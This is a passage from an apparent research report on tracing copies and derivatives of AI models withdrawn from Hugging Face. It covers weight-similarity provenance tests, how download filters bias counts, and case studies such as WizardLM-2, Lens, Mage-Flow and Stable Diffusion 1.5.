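The descriptions on model pages can help with such checks. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases, mostly fine-tunes, whose parents were known but whose descriptions had no metadata block. A simple program listed the model names in each description in order of appearance. The list included the correct parent in 54.3 percent of cases, nearly always in first place. Success would probably be lower among untagged repositories, because the test used derivatives whose parents were already documented. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no description page, and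 that these were missing far more often from models without recorded relatives. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) identifies undocumented base models and records scattered across different sites as the two most critical barriers for model producers and users trying to trace a model's origins.

### Family trees and missing links

The family trees that Laufer and colleagues built from uploaders' tags contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, and 40,922 chains in which a fine-tune was itself fine-tuned. About 21 percent of the fine-tunes therefore came from another fine-tune, and a count of the original model's direct derivatives would miss them. Most of the trees are broad. The data contain nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent, so the average fine-tune shares its parent with about 1,250 others. A few trees are also deep, reaching almost 40 generations.

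Quantized copies and adapters rarely have derivatives of their own, according to Laufer and colleagues, and merges are much less common than the other types. Fine-tunes that survive a withdrawal are therefore the most likely source of further derivatives, while people usually just run quantized copies.

Counting later generations of derivatives requires following the tags from one repository to the next. littlebird13's *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer* does this for up to ten steps. One missing tag can cut off a whole branch. If the makers of the two fine-tunes behind most of the Granite 3.1 tree had left the tag blank, the tree would have shown 16 derivatives instead of 146.

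People may make fewer new derivatives of a model as it ages, even if its owner leaves it online, so a slowdown after a model is withdrawn is not necessarily caused by the withdrawal. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest trees grew in S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then rapidly, before levelling off. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's Llama family fell from 44 percent of new derivatives in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026 without a general withdrawal. Models used for comparison should therefore be about as old as the withdrawn one.

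### What filters remove

Lambert and Brand count a tagged derivative only if its base model is on the list they track and it has more than five lifetime downloads. They also exclude copies made for local use, such as those in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers. They want to measure which models developers build on, and counting repackaged copies would inflate the figures, especially for small, popular models. The download threshold is meant to remove clutter, but spam still got through and distorted the June 2024 figures.

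These choices make sense for measuring developers' preferences. For measuring access after a withdrawal, they remove the copies that matter most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a withdrawn model has 40 tagged derivatives:

| Type | Tagged | With five or fewer downloads | Left after the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF and MLX copies | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Fine-tunes | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Adapters | 5 | 2 | 3 |
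| Total | 40 | 16 | 9 |

Before filtering, 35 repositories contain a complete set of weights that can run without the original. Only six remain after filtering, and none is a plain quantized copy of the withdrawn model. The 200-download threshold that Longpre and colleagues used to clean their download data would remove even more repositories. A study of popularity can ignore a GGUF copy with three downloads, but that copy may be the last public one of a withdrawn model.

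A study of withdrawals should therefore start with the unfiltered list and sort it by what each repository contains. The researcher still has to remove spam and empty repositories, but can identify them by checking for weight files instead of using download counts.

### Who gets credit for a download

When someone downloads a derivative, a researcher can credit the download to the derivative alone or also to the model it came from. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use the second, which they call Recursive Model Attribution, for some of their results.

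In one month, an original model might have 1,000 downloads, a quantized copy of it 600, a fine-tune 300 and a quantized copy of the fine-tune 100. The original's direct count is 1,000, and its recursive count, which includes the other three, is 2,000. If the owner then withdraws the original and downloads of the other three stay the same, the direct count falls to zero and the recursive count falls to 1,000. Both are correct, but the direct count describes traffic at the official source, while the recursive count describes continuing demand for anything built on the model.

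The choice matters because repackaged models are popular. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues credit 16.4 percent of downloads to lmstudio-community, an account that publishes quantized copies of other developers' models. That is the largest share of any account, compared with 9.6 percent for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Recursive attribution would move most of lmstudio-community's share to the developers whose models it repackages.

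Recursive counts credit a base model with downloads of its adapters as well as its own. A program that loads BASQUIAT-LORA fetches both the adapter and the base model, so a single user can add two downloads to the base model's count. After the base model is withdrawn, downloads of the adapter still count towards it, although they don't supply its weights. If a merge has two parents and each gets full credit, one download of the merge counts twice in the total. Dividing the credit requires a rule for the shares.

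Recursive attribution also depends on knowing each model's parents. For their detailed analysis, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record the origins and other features of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the hub's metadata often lacked this information. These models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads, but they are unlikely to include little-known mirrors and quantized copies.

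### Exact matches between files and tensors

The weights can reveal a relationship that the uploader didn't record. For unmodified copies, the simplest method is to compare file hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, whatever their names and tags. A researcher who has the hashes of a withdrawn model's weight files can check whether a suspected mirror is genuine.

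A file hash changes completely if even one byte does, so saving the same weights in another format or splitting them across files differently produces new hashes. Lan and colleagues' system partly solves this problem by hashing each tensor separately. A tensor is one table of weights, and a large model has hundreds of them. The system can therefore find identical tensors in files that otherwise differ.

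Tensor hashes can also link a fine-tune to its parent if training left some tensors unchanged. The maker of DiffusionLAIR SD1.5 trained only the part of Stable Diffusion that forms the image and froze the rest, including the text encoder. At the same precision, the frozen tensors should match the original's exactly. But a match proves descent only if the tensors are specific to the withdrawn model. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was taken ready-made from a model called CLIP, so a match there might only show that two image generators both use CLIP.

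Neither kind of hash works on quantized weights or on tensors that further training has changed. These need a test of similarity.

### Statistical tests of shared origin

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If one lists the weights of two models in the same order as x and y, their cosine similarity shows how closely the lists match:

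cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of x and y as vectors. A score near 1 means the two lists have nearly the same pattern of weights, and a score near 0 means they have no relation.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that combines this test with three others. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads about 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in the files instead of the full 15 gigabytes. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool converts its evidence into a probability and reports a match only at 0.9 or above.

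Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on models whose makers had documented the parentage. It picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in the scored group, with probabilities of at least 0.94. None of 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.66, so there were no false matches. The results are strong, but the sample is small for judging a search of an entire hub. The true false-match rate could still be almost 3 percent, which would produce nearly 3,000 false matches in a search of 100,000 unrelated repositories. The method is therefore safer for checking a short list of suspected derivatives than for counting every derivative on Hugging Face.

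Outside the scored group, the test also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can only compare models layer by layer. It gave no verdict on a copy in GPTQ, another quantized format, although it still ranked the true parent first. The test identified the type of derivative less reliably than the parent. It classed one very light fine-tune as a quantized copy, and it can mistake a copy at 4 bits or fewer for a fine-tune. Counts by type from such a test would need checking by hand.

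Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, take a different approach. In many networks, each block of layers calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. Thakur and Khoury multiply the tables of weights at the block's exit and entrance to get a square table M. Training gives M a strong diagonal in any model of this kind, related or not, so they remove that part:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

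In this formula, d is the number of rows in M, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test compares the remainders R of two models block by block and averages the cosine similarities. If the average exceeds the highest score between models known to be independent, the test classifies the two models as related.

Across 97 pairs from two sets of small networks, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. In the set of language models with about 30 million weights each, quantized copies averaged 0.999 and fine-tunes 0.980, while no unrelated pair exceeded 0.004. Ordinary cosine similarity separated these pairs equally well, so the more elaborate method isn't needed when an uploader just forgot the tag.

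Heavy retraining weakens the signal. Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's Llama 2 7B with three known descendants. The official chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001, so Code Llama was still easy to identify as a descendant, though a model retrained even more heavily might not be. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width.

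These scores don't show which model is the parent, since comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A. Two fine-tunes of one base also resemble each other, which creates a problem if the withdrawn model is itself a derivative. For example, the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained versions 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 separately from version 1.2, so a descendant of 1.4 could look like a relative of 1.5. Creation dates and page descriptions can help identify the parent, and finer comparisons may separate close relatives. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tested such comparisons on more than 110 pairs of language models. It uses the overall strength of patterns in the weights to distinguish independent models from those in the same series, and the directions of those patterns to compare models that share a base.

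In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers without copying its weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored about 0.002 against the models they imitated, no higher than unrelated models. A weight test correctly excludes distilled models because they are not derivatives in the sense used here, but they can preserve some of a withdrawn model's abilities.

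### Merges with several parents

A merge may resemble all its parents, so it is more useful to estimate how much each one contributed. This is possible because most merging methods approximately average the parents' weights. Suppose two weights in a base model are (10, 10). One fine-tune changes them to (12, 10), another changes them to (10, 14), and a merge of the two has (11, 12). Relative to the base, the first fine-tune changed the weights by (2, 0), the second by (0, 4) and the merge by (1, 2), so the merge contains half of each fine-tune's change.

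Bin Adil and Aamir do the same with about 500,000 sampled weights. They choose the shares, summing to one, that bring the weighted mixture of candidate parents closest to the merge. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result "ambiguous". Two of the parents differed from the base model in almost the same way, and the merging method had added random noise, so a mixture fit the weights only slightly better than a single parent did.

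The method works only if it is given the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and the tool identified Monarch-7B as the parent when it was among the candidates. Given only more distant ancestors, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents. A similar error could occur after a withdrawal if the withdrawn model is missing from the candidates. To include it, a researcher needs either a surviving copy of its weights or a fingerprint (the tool's record of sampled weights) made before the model became unavailable. A fingerprint takes only about 1.5 megabytes, so a hub or research group could keep one for every major model without storing the models.

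## Case reports of models withdrawn soon after release

Five models withdrawn between 2022 and 2026, four of them from Microsoft, show how quickly copies can appear. The evidence comes from press reports, uploaders' notes and saved versions of model pages. Saved pages often give only relative dates, such as "7 days ago", so many upload dates are approximate. Withdrawals are harder to date because a page that disappears leaves no record of when it went. They can be dated only to the period between the last day the page was known to be online and the first day somebody reported it missing.

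### GPT-4chan

The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the web forum 4chan and used bots to post its output there. The Gradient reports that Kilcher released the trained model in 2022 on Hugging Face, where visitors could also try it in their browsers. How long it remained freely downloadable is unknown.

Hugging Face restricted access in two steps. It first switched off the browser version. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained that the company was keeping the model online because Kilcher had clearly warned of its problems and the browser version was off. After further criticism from researchers, the company blocked all downloads indefinitely and looked for a way to give access for research only, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. This was a platform removal, although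 the model's page stayed up.

Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports over 1,400 downloads of GPT-4chan, and The Algorithmic Bridge reports over a thousand. Both can be right if the counts were taken on different days. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* presents the figure as "over 1,000 users", but a download counter can't show how many users a model had.

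People reportedly mirrored the model before the block, but the date of the first mirror and the mirrors' download counts are unknown.

### WizardLM-2

A Microsoft research team announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024, according to the model card of Microsoft AI's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), which is still available on a mirror. Microsoft deleted the release a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* cites a report by the news site The Information that the team had accidentally skipped a required toxicity test. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

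404 Media reports that several people downloaded the model in the few hours before its deletion and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub. Eleven days after the release, ethanc8 (2024) published a list of mirrors, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, without having checked that they were identical to the originals. ethanc8 also asked anyone with other copies on a hard disk to upload them, so private copies can become public long after a withdrawal.

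Quantized copies also appeared quickly. MaziyarPanahi published *WizardLM-2-8x22B-AWQ*, a 4-bit version of the largest model, in about April 2024, though it is unclear whether this was before or after the deletion. The user emsi published another 4-bit version, *WizardLM 2*, on Ollama, where its download counter showed 212 in April 2026. That figure covers only one copy on one service, and no comparable figure is available for the main Hugging Face mirrors.

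404 Media predicted that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. That prediction has so far held for the largest version. In January 2026 the hosting company Featherless still offered it to customers, using the mirror in the Hugging Face account alpindale (Featherless' *WizardLM-2 8x22B*). A mirror was still online in July 2026, 27 months after Microsoft deleted the model.

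### VibeVoice

VibeVoice is a family of Microsoft text-to-speech models that can generate long conversations between several speakers. Microsoft released the first model on 25 August 2025 and the weights of a larger one, known as VibeVoice-Large or VibeVoice-7B, a day later. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code because people had used the tool in ways that didn't match its stated purpose.

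The announcement is about the code and does not mention the weights. According to the page of *vibevoice-models*, a mirror, Microsoft removed the VibeVoice-Large repository also on 5 September. But someone created a community backup on 4 September, after the original code repository and models had gone, so 5 September may be the date of the announcement rather than the removal. VibeVoice-Large was therefore officially available for nine or ten days.

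The date of the first copy of VibeVoice's weights is unknown. The files in *vibevoice-models* came from an earlier mirror in the account aoi-ot, not from Microsoft. Copies of a mirror can keep a model available if that mirror disappears, but they also inherit any errors or tampering in it. Around September 2025, the user mrfakename updated the repository vibevoice/VibeVoice-7B. A search for only one of the model's two names could miss some of these copies.

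No dated download count is available for any mirror of VibeVoice-Large. Microsoft's own download counts can't substitute for one, because Microsoft withdrew only part of the VibeVoice family. On 28 July 2026, its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face listed 35,100 downloads in the past month for the smaller VibeVoice-1.5B and 649,000 for the newer VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B. A total for every repository with "VibeVoice" in its name would therefore include at least 684,000 monthly downloads of models that Microsoft still offered.

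### Lens

Lens is an image generator with 3.8 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale* reports that Microsoft released it on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. The files in Microsoft's *Lens* repository dated from around 15 May 2026. The repository was still online on 4 June but was gone by 2 July, so Microsoft withdrew the model about three to seven weeks after uploading it.

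A group called SceneWorks explains on the page for *Lens (base)*, its converted copy of the model, that Microsoft removed the original and that the group recovered the weights from another public repository. It gives the same account of a faster variant on the page for *Lens-Turbo*. Microsoft's reason for the removal is unknown.

SceneWorks recovered the weights from a repository run by Comfy-Org, the organisation behind ComfyUI, a program for generating images on one's own computer. Comfy-Org had repackaged Lens in ComfyUI's file layout. It had uploaded the files to its *Lens* repository by about 23 May, within about eight days of Microsoft's upload and at least 12 days before the withdrawal. The repository holds Lens and Lens-Turbo at their original 16-bit precision and in smaller, quantized 8-bit versions.

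An archived mirror with unmodified weights also existed by 28 May, while the original was still online. The mirror's page reproduces the model card of Guo, Luo and colleagues' *Lens* under a notice that the mirror is not the official source.

SceneWorks rebuilt the full model from three sources. It took the transformer that forms the image, the only component specific to Lens, from Comfy-Org. The text encoder is an unchanged copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the part that turns the result into pixels comes from the image generator FLUX.2. Both remained available from their own developers. SceneWorks compared its transformer with Comfy-Org's tensor by tensor and found them identical (SceneWorks' *Lens (base)*). This comparison can't establish that Comfy-Org's files match the ones Microsoft removed, though there is no sign that they differ.

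The counters for these copies differ enormously:

- A mirror in the account Jinstudio, with the model card of Guo, Luo and colleagues' *Lens*, had 10 downloads in the month to 27 June 2026.
- A page dated 8 September 2026 shows 19,546 downloads in the past month for Comfy-Org's *Microsoft Lens*. It comes from a third-party site that relays Hugging Face pages, so the date is less certain.
- Another reading of Comfy-Org's counter is 23,064, but its date could be either 27 May or 22 October 2026 (Comfy-Org's *Microsoft Lens*).
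- The counters on SceneWorks' rebuilt copies are blank, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of a quantized copy by tsolful, in *Lens-INT8*.

If the September date is right, that reading covers 30 days entirely after the withdrawal, and demand for the repackaged files was still substantial. The other reading's date is too uncertain to establish a trend. If it is from October, downloads rose by 18 percent after September, but if it is from May, the repository was only a few days old and most of the downloads came from the launch.

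The 19,546 downloads could have come from fewer than 19,546 people. Someone setting up Lens in ComfyUI needs three files: the transformer, the text encoder and the image decoder. If the hub counts each file, 19,546 downloads make at most about 6,500 complete sets. Some visitors may have wanted only the text encoder or the decoder, which work with other models.

Most of the measurable demand for Lens was for a version made for a popular program. A researcher who looked only for unmodified mirrors could have found the one with 10 downloads and wrongly concluded that interest had ended.

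### Mage-Flow

Mage-Flow is a family of six Microsoft models for generating and editing images, each with about 4 billion weights. Microsoft's *Mage*, the overview of the code repository, dates the release to 22 July 2026. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) covered it that day. One of the six model repositories, *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still online on 28 July.

Reports differ on when Microsoft removed the Mage-Flow models. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an automatically written digest, had reported by 29 July that the official pages returned 404 errors. M-vdBerg, who owns a mirror, describes in *Mage-Flow* downloading the files from Microsoft "before its removal, on/around 2026-07-30". The date could refer to the download or to the removal. If it refers to the download, it conflicts with the digest by a day, unless Microsoft removed the six repositories at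 different times. Microsoft most likely removed the models between 28 and 30 July, six to eight days after release.

Neither source gives a reason for the removal. The 404 errors suggest that Microsoft deleted the repositories or made them private, not that the hub disabled them. A copy of the code repository's overview has no withdrawal notice, but its latest news item is from 26 July, so the copy may predate the removal.

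Comfy-Org was again early, with files in its *Mage-Flow* repository dating from about 25 July, three days after the release and at least three days before the removal. They include four of the six models, at 16 and 8 bits. By 27 July, ajh-code had published a self-contained quantized copy for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in *Mage-Flow-NVFP4-Quality-AJH*.

SceneWorks had also converted the text encoder and image decoder, which all six models share (SceneWorks' *Mage-Flow*). Its page gives the version code of the Microsoft repository it used, which matches the code on the official page on 28 July. M-vdBerg's page has an unfilled placeholder where that code should be. It provides checksums, but they come from the mirror's owner, not Microsoft.

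Some repositories that look like complete copies of a model depend on the withdrawn original. *Mage-Flow*, by the user xocialize, offers transformers quantized to 4 and 8 bits, but its instructions fetch the text encoder and image decoder from Microsoft's repository. Once that repository is gone, the instructions fail, and new users have to find the missing parts elsewhere. Counting quantized repositories can therefore overstate how many complete image generators remain.

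The available download counts are small, and most are too early to measure demand after the withdrawal:

| Repository | Type | Downloads in past month | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfy-Org | Repackaged and quantized | 2 | 26 July 2026 |
| ajh-code | Quantized | 14 | 27 July 2026 |
| OsGo | Mirror | 7 | 8 September 2026 |
| M-vdBerg | Mirror | Not tracked | After the removal |

In the *Mage-Flow* case, only the figure for OsGo clearly covers a period after the removal. Comfy-Org's counter showed 2 when its files were about a day old. ComfyUI's *Mage-Flow* guide was still directing users to that repository on 26 August, so the count had probably risen considerably by then. M-vdBerg's mirror may have had many downloads or none.

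It is unconfirmed whether Mage-Flow's base-model tags remained after the original was withdrawn. The Comfy-Org page listed microsoft/Mage-Flow as its base model on 26 July, when the original was probably still online. The two mirrors, M-vdBerg's and OsGo's, show no model tree. The evidence from Lens is clearer, since SceneWorks' page reports the removal and still lists microsoft/Lens as the base model.

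### The cases compared

| Model | Time official | Withdrawn by | Stated reason | First documented copy | Downloads of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Unknown | Hugging Face | Researchers' objections | Unknown | Unknown; original had over 1,400 before the block |
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Microsoft | Missed toxicity test | Within hours of release | 212 on Ollama, April 2026; main mirrors unknown |
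| VibeVoice-Large | 9–10 days | Microsoft | Use against stated purpose (given for the code) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lens | About 3–7 weeks | Microsoft | Unknown | Within about 8 days of upload | 19,546 a month for the repackaged copy, September 2026 (date uncertain) |
| Mage-Flow | 6–8 days | Microsoft | Unknown | About 3 days after release | 7 a month for one mirror, September 2026 |

In the three cases where the first copy can be dated, that copy appeared before the withdrawal. The times to first copy are upper limits, because someone may have made an earlier copy that was private or has since disappeared. The motives for copying differed. People re-uploaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it, but Comfy-Org repackaged Lens and Mage-Flow as part of its ordinary work, days before they disappeared. A developer who wants to withdraw a model before any public copy exists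 may therefore have less time if a popular program supports the model from the start.

Some people copy models as a precaution. Around September 2025, the Hugging Face account *backups* held 15 models, including several that their developers had not withdrawn. None of the ten listed on its front page showed more than 39 downloads, and its copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528 showed 5. Low demand is expected while the official version is online, so it doesn't indicate how much people would use a copy after a withdrawal.

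### What case reports can establish

A dated page with downloadable weights is good evidence that a copy existed on that day. Several dated pages can show that a model remained available for months or years, as with WizardLM-2. A copy may still be removed later. M-vdBerg, for example, offers to take down the Mage-Flow mirror if a rights holder asks.

A copy of a withdrawn model may still be hard to find or use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removal from hubs makes copies harder for some people to find and can be a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. The cases are consistent with this. SceneWorks could rebuild Lens from three repositories and check the result, but someone who only wanted to generate an image from a prompt might have given up after getting a 404 error.

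The cases also cannot show how many people used a withdrawn model, because most of the counters are blank, undated or cover the wrong period. The repositories with the most complete documentation are not necessarily the most popular.

It is also unclear how typical these cases are. Four of the five models came from one large company whose releases attract attention. WizardLM-2, VibeVoice, Lens and Mage-Flow also had licences that allowed redistribution, so a careful archivist had little reason not to copy them. A model from an unknown developer, or one whose licence forbids copying, might leave fewer public copies.

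The greatest difficulty is that cases become known largely because copies survive. Journalists write about a deleted model that is spreading, and a mirror's owner explains why the mirror exists. If an owner deletes a model and no copy appears, there is usually nothing to report. The effect depends on three numbers:

share of reported cases with a copy = p × r₁ / (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀)

Here p is the true share of withdrawals that leave a public copy, r₁ is the chance that such a case gets reported, and r₀ is the chance of a report when no copy appears.

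Suppose developers withdraw 100 models soon after release, and public copies of 40 remain. Half of those 40 withdrawals are reported, as are two of the other 60. A researcher who collects all 22 reports will find surviving copies in 20 of them, or 91 percent, although copies survived in only 40 percent of the withdrawals.

Copies reportedly or demonstrably survived in all five cases described here. If the cases were a random sample of withdrawals and only 40 percent of withdrawals left copies, the chance of this would be about 1 percent. With the reporting rates in the example, it would be about 62 percent. Five out of five is therefore weak evidence that copies usually survive. The cases are also not fully independent, since Comfy-Org supplied early copies of both Lens and Mage-Flow.

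Listing the withdrawals before looking for copies would be a better way to address this bias than collecting more reports of the same kind, which would not remove it. Lambert and Brand's daily record of public models could supply such a list, for instance every repository that disappeared within 30 days of its creation. A researcher would have to exclude renamed repositories, empty ones and failed uploads, then search for copies of the remaining models by name, base-model tag and, where hashes survive, content. Models with no copies found would be the cases that news reports leave out, although some might still have private or renamed copies.

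## Downloads before and after the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for 22 months when its developer removed it from Hugging Face. It was the site's most popular image generator at the time. Download counts survive for the original from before the removal and for the copies that replaced it from afterward. They show heavy demand for the copies, but they don't show how much the removal reduced demand, because downloads of similar models that stayed online were falling too.

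### Release, removal and mirrors

The New York company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and the edit history of its README file goes back to the 20th of that month. Stability AI, which had funded the work, asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property but later reversed the request, according to a thread on the model's page (Hugging Face's *Report : Legal issue(s)*). *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) lists the model among the ten most downloaded in August 2023, when Hugging Face had more than 300,000 model repositories.

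Runway removed the repository on Thursday, 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train the model. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models and code it wasn't actively maintaining. A few days before the removal, the researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by safety experts who had asked several companies similar questions, suggests that these questions prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down.

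Copies were already on the hub by then, and others appeared within days:

| Repository | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TuringRM/stable-diffusion-v1-5 | 20 August 2023 | Duplicate of Runway's repository |
| ashllay/stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive | 29 August 2024 | Duplicate of a mirror in the account botp |
| Comfy-Org/stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive | About August 2024 | Two weight files |
| stable-diffusion-v1-5/stable-diffusion-v1-5 | By 7 September 2024 | Mirror of Runway's repository |
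| hyliu/sd1.5backup | Unknown | One compressed archive of 15.2 gigabytes |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available without interruption because other copies existed. TuringRM had made one a year before the withdrawal. ashllay made another, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* (2024), on the day of the removal, according to its file history. ashllay copied it from another mirror, so at least one more already existed. Civitai also still hosted the model and hundreds of derivatives when IEEE Spectrum published its article.

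The user mcmonkey uploaded the weights in Comfy-Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. A version of the file list saved in late 2024 gives their age as four months. The 4.27-gigabyte file has the same hash as Runway's, which makes it an exact copy, according to the description that ZXC172 copied along with the files. The 2.13-gigabyte file is a conversion to 16-bit precision.

The most used copy, called the community mirror below, is in the account stable-diffusion-v1-5. A user called sd-legacy, the account's only member, maintains it. To switch to the mirror, a programmer only has to replace "runwayml" in the old address with "stable-diffusion-v1-5".

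### What the monthly counters show

A log of trending models on Hugging Face recorded the original's 30-day download counter daily in the summer of 2023. For August 2024, IEEE Spectrum cites Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, who put downloads in the past month at over 6 million. Counts for the community mirror come from three saved versions of its account page and a later collection of image generators.

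| Repository | Date of reading | Downloads in past month |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 July 2023 | 7.77 million |
| Original | 9 August 2023 | 8.20 million |
| Original | August 2024 | Over 6 million |
| Community mirror | About January 2025 | 2.98 million |
| Community mirror | By April 2025 | 3.77 million |
| Community mirror | By November 2025 | 2.36 million |
| Community mirror | By March 2026 | 1.51 million |

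The January date comes from Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, which describes an update of 7 September 2024 as four months old. The later versions of *SD v1.5*, the same account page and the collection, Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, are undated, and only a latest possible date is known for each. They can be ordered by the mirror's number of "likes", because a model rarely loses many. The mirror had 271 likes in the January version, then 515, 886 and 969.

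Likes are a poor guide to downloads. The original had 11,200 likes on a saved page from about the middle of 2024, and a re-upload starts from zero. The mirror had fewer than a tenth as many likes as the original, but a quarter to more than half as many monthly downloads in August 2024. A researcher who sorted by likes to find important copies could easily miss it.

The collection includes several copies of the model. As of March 2026, the community mirror had 1.51 million downloads in the previous month, Comfy-Org's archive had 163,000, and a mirror in the benjamin-paine account had 1,070. The community mirror accounted for 90 percent of the total of about 1.67 million.

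The community account also hosts a copy of the inpainting version, a related model that fills in missing parts of an image. The copy's download counter rose from 559,000 to 3.31 million between the first two saved versions of the account page and had fallen to 476,000 by the third. Since sd-legacy had not updated the files since 6 September 2024, the temporary sixfold increase looks more like an automated job than a wave of new users. Together, the two models would show 7.08 million downloads by April 2025, more than Allen's figure for the original, so any comparison has to count them separately.

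### An old model in a list of new ones

Longpre and colleagues' leaderboard for models created between August 2024 and August 2025 includes "stable-diffusion-v1-5" with 2.4 percent of downloads and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" with 1.1 percent. Their combined 3.5 percent exceeds the 2.8 percent for the top entry, the language model DeepSeek-R1.

The entries are almost certainly the community mirror and Comfy-Org's archive, although the leaderboard doesn't include full addresses. The titles match, both repositories date from around the start of the period, and Runway's original was nearly two years too old to qualify.

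The dataset released by Longpre and colleagues has no downloads of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 for comparison, because it starts in February 2025, five months after the removal. An earlier version of their description gave the range as June 2020 to August 2025, but they have since corrected the start date. The study itself goes back to 2020, but it leaves out models that were no longer public.

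The copies appear among new models because the rolling window filter uses the repository's creation date. It stopped counting downloads of Runway's repository after a year, in October 2023. When sd-legacy uploaded the same weights about a year later, the new repository had a new creation date, so the filter began counting their downloads again.

This can badly distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old model gets 6 million downloads a month until its owner withdraws it at the end of August 2024, and a mirror created the next day gets 3 million a month from then on.

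| Period | Actual downloads a month | Downloads after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2024 | 6 million | 0 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 3 million | 3 million |
| From September 2025 | 3 million | 0 |

Actual traffic halves at the withdrawal, but the filtered figure rises from zero to 3 million. A year later it falls back to zero, although nothing has happened to the model or its users.

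In a revised version of their study, Longpre and colleagues also test a six-month limit and no limit at all. With the six-month limit, the mirror would still disappear, but in about March 2025. Without a limit, the artefact goes away, but old models that automated software keeps loading make up much more of the total. A study of withdrawals would do better to give every mirror the creation date of the model it copies, so that the filter treats the original and its copies alike.

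Recursive attribution, which credits downloads to a model's ancestors, doesn't solve the problem either. According to the revised version, if a copy's parent is missing from the snapshot of public models, the download is credited to the account that hosts the copy. Downloads of a mirror would therefore count toward the mirror's host even if the mirror correctly listed Runway's repository as its parent.

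### The retention ratio

To say that a withdrawal reduced downloads by some amount, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the model had stayed up. The retention ratio expresses this comparison as a single number:

R = M / E

M is the total number of downloads of all known mirrors in a given period after the withdrawal. E is the number of downloads the original would have had in that period if its owner had left it online. A ratio M/E of 1 means that the mirrors had as many downloads as the original would have had, and a ratio of 0 means that they had none.

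Nobody can observe E directly. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 downloads a month, falling by 5 percent each month as users move to newer models. The owner withdraws it, and three months later its mirrors have 600,000 downloads a month. Without the withdrawal, the original would by then have had

1,000,000 × 0.95³ = 857,375

downloads a month. The retention ratio is 600,000 / 857,375, or 70 percent. A naive comparison with the last month before the withdrawal gives 60 percent, because it blames the withdrawal for a decline that was coming anyway.

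The gap between the naive figure and the retention ratio widens with time. If the mirrors still had 480,000 monthly downloads a year after the withdrawal, the naive figure would be 48 percent. Expected monthly downloads would have fallen to about 540,000, so the retention ratio would be 89 percent. If a model's use was growing instead, the naive comparison would make the withdrawal look less effective than it was.

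The ratio measures only flow, so a low value for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be compatible with its unbroken availability.

### What can distort the ratio

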